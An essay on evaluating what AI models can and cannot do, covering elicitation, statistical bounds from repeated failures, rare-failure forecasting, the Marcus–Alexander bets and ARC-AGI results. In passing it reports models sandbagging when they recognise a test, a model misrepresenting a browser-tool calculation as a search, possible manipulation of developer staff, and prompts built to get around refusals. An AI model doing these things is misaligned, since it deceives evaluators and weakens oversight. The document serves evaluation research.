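If an adjustment inside the model fixes half of its failures, the model already had the means to solve those problems. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had proposed a test of this sort in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained further on public code. They gave Codex programming problems, each after three solved examples. In some prompts the examples were correct, and in others each contained a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and an instruction to write correct code regardless helped only a little.

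To tell this from inability, Chen and colleagues set two conditions:

1. The model can produce the output that the user would prefer. It is enough if better prompts, a little further training or a change to its internals brings the ability out without teaching it anything new. It is also enough if the model succeeds at another task that requires the same ability.
2. The model can distinguish cases where the user wants that output from cases where the user wants something else.

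A model that meets both conditions and still produces the worse output could have done better but did not. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment, as opposed to incompetence. Codex met the first condition, because it wrote better code after seeing correct examples. The evidence that it met the second is weaker, because Chen and colleagues assumed, without testing, that a little training would be enough for Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

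The researchers also considered whether buggy examples were so unfamiliar that they threw the model off, in which case it really could not write good code after them. They thought this unlikely because public code is full of such bugs. The more likely cause is the training itself, which rewarded Codex for continuing a text plausibly, and in real files buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples, but the gap between their scores with and without buggy examples widened, which the rising scores alone would not reveal.

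A related experiment is harder to classify. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models had to finish a half-written function. They passed 41–55% of the tests when the first half was sound, 0.5–3% when it contained a potential bug, and 4–9% when it was deleted. The models could evidently have done better with the buggy code, but one conjecture in the paper is that they are insensitive to such small changes, and failing to spot a bug is an inability. Developers now routinely train models on human feedback, one of the remedies Chen and colleagues suggested, so neither result can replace a test of a current coding agent.

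### Producing and understanding

The Codex researchers asked whether a model could have written something better. Another group asked whether models understand what they write. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. Let g be performance at generating and u performance at understanding, on a task t. Their hypothesis is that

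if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is a reasonably large margin. In words, a person who writes as well as the model will understand clearly better.

"The Generative AI Paradox" measured understanding in two ways. In the first, a model that could write a good answer had to pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both wrote better answers than people but were worse at picking the right one. Models fell further behind people when the wrong options were subtle. GPT-4's accuracy at choosing a summary for a news article fell from 100% with easy wrong options to 19% with hard ones, while people stayed accurate. In the second, models answered questions about their own output. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

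For images, Midjourney drew the pictures. Separate models then matched pictures to captions or answered questions about them, and did worse than people.

The image results support the hypothesis less well than the language results do. Midjourney produced the pictures but other systems judged them, so a poor judgement shows nothing about what Midjourney understands. West and colleagues also assumed, without measuring it, that people would answer questions about their own work almost perfectly. Even the language tests favour writing a reply over choosing one, because many replies can count as good but only one listed option is correct.

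Earlier studies found that models could detect errors and invented references in their own output, which is evidence against a gap between producing text and judging it. It is still unclear whether models from 2026 show this gap. A fair repeat of the test would have one system both write and judge the text, and would also test people on their own writing.

### What errors unlike human ones reveal

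Some critics conclude from failures like these that the systems lack a world model, an internal representation of things and how they change. Marcus based a similar argument on GPT-2's miscounting of trophies, and he and Davis followed up with their tests of GPT-3.

*Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026), gives a more careful version. A person's skill at one task usually predicts their skill at similar ones, but AI systems win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then fail problems for schoolchildren. They answer a question correctly in one wording and get it wrong in another, and they confidently summarise books that do not exist. Mitchell concludes that whatever world models these systems have, if any, "are not like ours". She suggests this is because they learn passively from text, while people have bodies,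 explore, and care about what happens.

Mitchell also reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds the opposing view that predicting text well requires a model of the world that produced it. But Sutskever agrees that AI models generalise much worse than people do.

A less dramatic explanation for the same errors is that a system may have learned many skills separately, each strong where its training data were rich and shallow elsewhere. On this view, strange errors show the limits of particular skills and need not all come from one missing part. The causes Długosz and colleagues found for one drop in scores and the single fragile stage in Llama-3.3-70B both fit this account well. Mitchell's own main example is the failure of 2024 models on Apple's kiwi problem, which has the rival explanations already described.

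One way to tell the two views apart is to check whether a model's answers about a single situation agree with each other. Suppose a tester asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and then how many he would have after eating the five small ones. A model that subtracts five at any mention of five small kiwis will answer 185 both times, while one that represents the situation will answer 190 and 185. A model that answers 188 and 183 has added wrongly but kept track of what happened, so arithmetic is its weak skill. The test needs many unfamiliar situations, since a model could have learned only this type of question.

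How far new training carries over can also help show which ability is missing. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra relevant clause. It improved slightly on problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two extra clauses, which suggests it learned a narrow skill, at least in that small model. Researchers can also change a model's internal representation of a situation and see whether every answer that depends on it changes to match. Qu and Gomes did something similar within single problems, copying the model's internal states from one version of a problem into another and measuring how far the answer shifted.

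For word problems, the evidence so far points more to uneven skill than to a missing world model. Mitchell's broader claim may still be true, but almost any odd error would support it, and testers can't use it to decide which ability to examine next. It does imply that exams which predict what people can do elsewhere may predict little about models, so testers have to check each skill separately.

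### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Successes need the same diagnosis, because a model that uses a shortcut can appear to have the ability. Mitchell describes a network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, but relied partly on the rulers that doctors had often placed beside malignant lesions before photographing them. Controlled variation can test for this too, by removing the ruler from a picture or adding one beside a benign lesion and checking whether the answer changes.

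*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asked models whether a set of logical conditions could all be true together. A model that tends to answer "yes" can score well on this question without being able to solve the problem, so the study also required models to give values that satisfied every condition, and checked them with software.

A third possibility is that the model has memorised the test items. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which Mitchell takes as a strong sign that it had already seen the earlier problems. The obvious remedy is to test with new problems, which software can produce in bulk. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a generator of school-style problems whose designers estimate that it has more than 90 trillion distinct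 solution templates, not counting changes of names and numbers. The generator also keeps the full calculation behind each problem, so a checker can examine a model's written steps as well as its final answer.

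## How many failures are needed to bound what a model can do

A generator of fresh problems lets a tester repeat a test as often as the budget allows. If every attempt fails, the tester can work out how high the model's success rate could still be, but can't conclude that it is zero.

### No successes in n attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume for now that p never changes and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, an unbroken run of failures is unlikely. Statisticians usually reject any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest p that survives, the 95% upper limit, satisfies

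(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. After 60 failures the exact limit is 4.9%, and the shortcut gives 5%. For 99% confidence, 0.01 takes the place of 0.05 and the limit is higher:

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit | 99% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
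| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 4,603 | 0.065% | 0.10% |

Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of a cancer drug that damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. But it could still be 28%, and Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on such evidence.

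Claims that a model cannot do something dangerous need far more attempts. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider models that might manipulate employees of the company that built them. As an example standard for arguing that a model cannot do this, they suggest 99% confidence that it succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting that standard takes at least 4,603 attempts with no successes, since 0.999^n must be no more than 0.01, where n is the number of attempts. A test plan that allowed one success would need about 6,600 attempts.

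Thousands of attempts may be feasible for a task that software can mark. But Dassanayake and colleagues also say that realistic tests of manipulation need human participants. Ten tasks would then take about 46,000 encounters between the model and a person, so their example is hardly practical for the danger they have in mind.

### Success within k attempts

Someone who wants to misuse a model may need only one success, which is what pass@k measures. For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it equals

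1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A model that only just met the 0.1% standard would have the same chance over 1,000 attempts. The 60 failures are also less reassuring by this formula, because a model at the upper limit of 4.9% would have a 95% chance of at least one success in another 60 attempts.

Retrying helps only a person who can recognise a success and tolerate the failures. An attacker can run malicious code to see whether it works. Manipulation is harder to retry, since an employee who notices one clumsy attempt will probably be warier of the next.

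It is also a mistake to put a benchmark's average success rate into the formula instead of applying the formula to each task and then averaging the results. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 100 tasks would solve about 63 of them if it had 100 attempts at each. Another model could have the same 1% average because it always solves one task and never solves the rest, and with 100 attempts at each it would still solve only one.

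*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with limited data by fitting a curve to the spread of success rates across tasks and averaging the formula over that curve. How quickly retrying helps depends on how many tasks have success rates near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works this out for a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large k, the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). A smaller α means that more tasks have success rates near zero and that retrying helps more slowly.

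### When the attempts count for less

Sixty runs at temperature zero may give nearly the same answer sixty times, which is little better than one attempt. Failures can also share a less obvious cause. If a tester runs six prompts ten times each, but success depends entirely on the wording, there are only six independent attempts, and the 95% limit is 39%, not 4.9%. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that a model may recognise a test and underperform on purpose, in which case even 4,603 failures could have a single cause.

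The limit also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. If the tester draws 60 tasks at random from a collection and the model tries each once and fails them all, the 4.9% is a limit on its average success rate over that collection. The model could still solve a few tasks in the collection every time, and users may bring quite different tasks.

Weak prompting is the most serious problem, because more attempts don't correct it. The models that had to answer Web of Lies immediately would have scored no better than chance however many times they were run. No number of refusals shows the limit of a model's ability either, so Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, training the model further to bring out the behaviour, or using prompts designed to get around its refusals.

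### Answers that a model never gives

A model may know some facts that it never states, however many times a tester samples its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such knowledge using about 1,700 factual questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as whom a person married or which company makes a vehicle. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers.

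Gekhman and colleagues then paired every correct answer with every wrong one. They measured a model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score, and compared two sources for that score:

- Expressed knowledge uses the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.
- Encoded knowledge uses the model's internal states. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones by these states, using questions about other people and things so that it could not just learn the facts itself.

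The internal score did better for every model, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and only 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of the questions. In 7.2% of the questions, the classifier did this and the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

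For each of those questions, 1,000 failures show with 95% confidence that the model has at most a 0.3% chance of writing a correct answer. This limit applies to the model's output under that prompt, not to what it has learned, and so perhaps not to what further training could bring out. However, recognizing a correct answer that someone else supplies is easier than producing it, and a user who sees only the output doesn't benefit from an answer that never appears.

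The results also indicate how much the benefit of retrying depends on recognising a correct answer. The models' most straightforward answer was right for 21% of the questions. At least one of the 1,000 answers was right for 44%, but taking the most common answer gave the right one for only 22%, and letting the classifier choose raised this to 24%.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Ecologists have a related problem when they catch some of the species in a forest and want to know how many they have missed. If they have seen many species only once, there are probably many more they haven't seen at all. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to language models.

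Let n₁ be the number of items that have appeared exactly once, n₂ the number that have appeared twice, and so on. The basic estimate of how many new items would turn up if the sample doubled is

n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …

If 100 items have been seen once, 40 twice, 15 three times and none more often, the estimator predicts that the same number of further answers would add 100 − 40 + 15 = 75 new items. For t times as many further answers, it multiplies the successive terms by t, t², t³ and so on. When t is greater than 1, these multipliers grow quickly, and small chance variations in the counts soon make the estimate unreliable. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms.

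Li and colleagues repeatedly asked nine models to list mathematical theorems and human diseases, checked the names against reference sources, and estimated how many each model would name in total if they collected a hundred times as many further answers. ChatGPT-4o named 702 theorems, with an estimated total of 1,189. ChatGPT-3.5 named more, 868, but had a lower estimated total of 1,064. They conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, although on theorems seven of the nine had already expressed more than half.

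The totals are hard to believe as measures of knowledge. The total is 1,331 theorems for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 201 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far stronger model. The method probably measures how much a model's answers to a fixed request vary. A model that keeps listing the most famous theorems will score low even if it could state and prove many others when asked about them by name. The method also has little data to use when an answer practically never appears, as in the extreme cases that Gekhman and colleagues found.

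### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

Even a tiny failure rate can matter once a model is in use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably miss this, but the model would fail about a hundred times if users sent it ten billion prompts.

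One response is to make each sample more informative. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a form of importance sampling in which researchers create an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, then correct for the difference between the two versions. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples with no harmful output give an upper limit of only about 1 in 170. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards unfinished outputs whose internal signals suggest that the rare event is near.

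Methods that rely on an unsafe version of a model can miss failures that version doesn't favour. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* gives the hypothetical example of an unsafe version that insults people only with the word "numbskull". Mixing it into the original model makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the estimate misses insults that use "buffoon".

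Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from one set of queries to a much larger one. They give each query i its own probability p_i of producing the unwanted behaviour. The chance of seeing it at least once over n queries is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n),

which can be high even if no single p_i is. To forecast the worst query in a large deployment, they convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

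Jones and colleagues tried the forecasting method on model-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. But they assumed that the later queries would be of the same kind as the test queries, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

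Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts labeled "toxic", forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They note that if the test set lacks some rare kind of input, the line describes only the other kinds, and a better forecasting method may not be able to fix that. They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

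OpenAI tests new models in conditions closer to real use by replaying past conversations and having the new model write the next reply. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts of how often the model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that one forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The model sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, and they expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service.

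After GPT-5.4's release, they also audited about 700,000 real replies and found no new type of misbehaviour. The 3/n shortcut would give a limit of about 1 in 230,000, but they claim only 1 in 35,000 because they assumed the audit would reliably detect a behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. The zero-success formula assumes that the tester would recognise every success. Where that is doubtful, the same run of apparent failures supports a much weaker limit.

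## Estimating how long a limit will last

An upper limit on a model's success rate applies only to that model, which its developer may replace within months. Anyone who relies on the limit must therefore estimate how long it will last. No formula gives that estimate, so the best evidence is how earlier claims about what models could not do turned out. Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander have argued over those claims since 2022, starting with the prompts that GPT-2 got wrong.

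### Rerunning old failures

*My Bet* describes a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and argues that they require true intelligence. Within a year or two, a bigger model of the same sort can do those tasks, and the critics find slightly less trivial ones. To support this, Alexander gave Marcus's old prompts to the newest version of GPT-3. It correctly answered five to seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked. He gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed.

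In one story, someone drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it. The original GPT-3 continued it with "You are now dead." In the newer model's continuation, the person takes a sip to find out whether the grape juice has spoiled the taste. The newer model got its half mark for a story about a lawyer with stained trousers, in which it still sent the lawyer to court in a bathing suit but added that this was not normal court attire. Alexander also tried a similar new example alongside each prompt, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples.

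In a joint reply with his collaborator Ernest Davis, Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had risen, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts the older model got wrong, so he could not have seen whether the newer model failed on prompts the older one got right.

This flaw can make an unchanged model appear to improve. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 prompts correctly. It fails about 50 of them, and if someone reruns only those 50 on the same model, it will get about 25 right. Its score on the old failures has risen from zero to about 50%. Rerunning the 50 earlier successes would also produce about 25 correct answers, so the overall score would still be about 50%.

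This kind of luck probably does not explain the GPT-2 results. If GPT-2 had a 20% chance on each of the nine prompts, roughly its accuracy on Marcus's pilot benchmark, and the attempts were independent, a second run would get five or more right only about 2% of the time. The GPT-3 results are less certain. Davis reran all the questions from the article that Alexander had sampled and found a much smaller improvement. There were fewer absurd answers, and some answers were corrected while others got worse.

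Marcus also cared less about particular prompts than about general weaknesses in physical, social and biological reasoning and in keeping track of objects. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of the same kinds within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Davis had just got a wrong answer from GPT-3 on his first try, despite using the then-fashionable prompt "Let's think step by step". He asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 answered nine months, explaining that a new cow takes that long to be born.

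Each side had chosen a test it was likely to win. A model can pass Alexander's test by doing better on a few published sentences. It can answer 98% of questions correctly and still fail Marcus's, because two experts searching for a day will find plenty of errors in the other 2%. A fairer test would give the old and new models the same fresh questions from each of Marcus's categories and compare the share each gets right.

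Alexander conceded part of this. Even if someone fixed every silly mistake in ELIZA, an early chatbot, a critic could still fairly say that it had no real understanding. Alexander suspected that Marcus was wrong about GPT models but did not think his own reruns proved it.

### The image bet

Alexander also made a bet with fixed terms. In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw all the parts of a complicated scene but often combined them wrongly. Critics call this a failure of compositionality, the ability to build a whole from its parts as the instructions specify. Alexander expected the problem to go away with "a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor thought it required an internal model of the world and was as hard as building general AI. They bet $100 on five prompts:

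- a woman in a library, drawn as stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth;
- an oil painting of a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat;
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail;
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick;
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

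The best model available on 1 June 2025 would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced an image that was right in every detail.

| Date | Best model tested | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | about 3 | Alexander |
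| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 | Gwern Branwen |

Alexander had claimed victory on the second row in a September 2022 blog post, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (Astral Codex Ten). He judged that Imagen had succeeded on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a small hat. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that evaluates models with human judges, got involved.

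Its staff first described the images without seeing the prompts, so that the prompts wouldn't influence what they saw. Nobody described a bell on the llama's tail, a farmer or a cathedral. Ten of them then compared the images with the prompts. Nine approved the best picture of the cat, but the ten split evenly on the best picture of the llama, which had something like a globe on its rear. After these results, Alexander withdrew the claim.

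Forecasters made a similar mistake. On the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters collectively put the chance at 90%. Alexander later wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that users of prediction markets had put it at 62%. But at the start of 2024, Edwin Chen (2024) of Surge AI reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that DALL-E 3 had passed only two prompts and Midjourney none. Most forecasters and Alexander had expected the weakness to end sooner than it did, while Vitor had expected it to last much longer.

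The terms required only one correct image in ten for each prompt, so they tested capability rather than reliability. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten images and the farmer in only two, but each prompt counted as one pass. A model that draws the farmer correctly 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, but a user who asks once will get a wrong image four times out of five. Even a model with a 7% success rate would pass about half the time. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, drawing all five scenes correctly on the first try.

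### What a fallen example proves

Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet, but not that image models had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they or images made to match them could have entered the training data. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

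Memorised pictures cannot fully explain the five successes. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene he had apparently made up, in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. But it failed a longer prompt of Alexander's that reused much of the bet, with a fox in lipstick that holds a red basketball, reads a newspaper and has a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. If memorised pictures mainly explained its successes, the familiar parts should have helped. These few examples fit better with a limit on how many unusual details GPT-4o could combine at once, which Alexander compares to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

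Vitor claimed that the prompts required a model of the world and that systems like DALL-E could not have one. GPT-4o's success shows that at least one of these claims was false, but not which. Alexander thinks "real understanding" is what people call pattern matching when the patterns are deep enough, so the distinction hardly matters to him. Marcus would say that the five prompts did not require understanding.

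Marcus predicted that finding counterexamples would still be easy at the end of 2027, since he regards the limitations as inherent in language models. That date is still a year away, and testing the prediction requires a definition of "easy". Marcus found half a dozen failures in GPT-4o in less than an hour, so the test could use a one-hour limit. Someone who has not tried the model before could spend the hour writing prompts whose answers a child could check, then count how many the model fails on most attempts. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the weakness was shrinking, even if some failures always remained.

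### Tests built around what models cannot do

The ARC-AGI benchmarks offer a longer record with better measurements. François Chollet created the first in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. People find the tasks fairly easy, and each version focuses on something that models did badly at the time.

| Version | Task | Early score | Later scores |
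|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer the rule that changes one coloured grid into another from a few examples | About 20% (2020 contest) | 53.5% (2024 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, but with several steps or rules that interact | Under 5% (early 2025) | 24% (2025 contest), 91.25% (2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Play a new game with no instructions and no stated goal | 0.5% (March 2026) | 7.78% (July), 62.7% (September), 81.2% (December) |

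Contest entrants must use limited hardware without internet access, so commercial models often score higher. On ARC-AGI-2, IntuitionLabs lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% in December 2025, when the contest record was 24%. A year later, four teams in the contest passed 85%, the level the organisers had set for their grand prize (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

Language models made progress on ARC-AGI-1 when OpenAI's o1 and o3 learned to work through a problem before answering. According to the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, models without reasoning training still did badly on the test in March 2026, despite years of growth in size. This fits neither side's view in the earlier dispute well. Alexander had expected models that were bigger but "otherwise basically no different" to solve such problems, and on this test they did not. Marcus had called for different approaches,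 but the one that worked was still a language model, trained differently. A claim that "systems of this kind" will always fail may be true of the exact design but still be a poor forecast of how the same companies' products will perform in two years.

#### How ARC-AGI-3 fell in six months

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how few actions it needs to complete a level. If a typical successful person needs h actions and the model needs a, the level is worth

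(h / a)²

up to a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. The test stops after five times the human number. Later levels also count for more than earlier ones.

A formula like this can make steady progress look sudden. A model that went from taking twice as many actions as people to taking the same number would raise its score from 25% to 100%. But this does not seem to be the main reason for the jump in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize observed in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's mechanics. Before the launch, the designers had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could complete. In the setup that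 suited it best, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

That setup accounts for much of the score. Under standard conditions, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. Astra scored 62.7% that way, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.78% under standard conditions. Some of what looked like Sol's limits at the time came from the software running it. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests, but Sol completed all six levels with the two settings on.

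Scores achieved with software written for particular games (a harness) are weaker evidence. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude models nearly solved the public games in July. That result shows what the models could do with a harness on an easier set of games, but not how they would do on the private games, which the Foundation deliberately made different.

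By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% under standard conditions, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The Foundation says the result does not amount to general intelligence because the games are closed, predictable worlds. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can invent new ideas.

#### Narrow training and human scores

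A high score on these tests can come from narrow practice as well as general ability. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's correct number codes for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. The Foundation concluded that ARC data were well represented in its training. A developer can also use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. Faisal mentions a network trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, well above the winner of the previous year's contest. It had only 76 million parameters, too few for anyone to credit it with broad reasoning ability.

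The best offline systems combine many techniques. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write, test and revise programs to transform the grids, and that keep files of confirmed and rejected rules while playing the games. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Marcus's 2022 position included an exception for language models combined with symbolic systems, so results like this do not refute it.

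The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person completes them all. For ARC-AGI-1, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. A model can therefore score well below 100% and still do better than most people.

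### Hard problems can fall before easy ones

GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture when it was scoring 7.78% on games that members of the public could play. This graph theory problem had been open since the 1970s. The task was to show that every network in which no single link holds two parts together has a collection of loops that passes along every link exactly twice. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed.

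These results show that we can't reliably estimate how long a limit will last by ranking tasks by human difficulty and assuming that models will master them in that order. Someone who predicted in July that a model was years away from research mathematics because it could not play simple games would already have been wrong. For the same reason, a model's failure at a task that seems easier gives testers little assurance that a dangerous ability is still far off.

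In mathematics, unlike many other fields, a computer or an expert can check a proof, which gives developers a clear signal to train on and lets a system discard its failed attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models progress fastest where they have both enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers. If so, an easy and reliable way to check answers is a better sign that a limit will end soon than how hard people find the task.

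### Forecasts checked against events

Most of these stories come from people who had already taken a side in the argument. Forecasting studies are more useful because they set the question and record the answers before the outcome is known.

The largest error in timing concerns virology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. When the Institute had the test run with its partner SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

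An error of five years or more suggests that many of the forecasters misjudged how fast AI would improve, and they must also have misjudged how good models already were, because o3 reached that level within months of the survey. Running the test on a current model before asking for forecasts would have corrected part of the error with little effort. The error mattered because the median expert thought this ability would raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

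A later study by the same institute found an error in the other direction. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had the internet alone, and others had language models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

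| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant, so the trial found no sign that the models helped.

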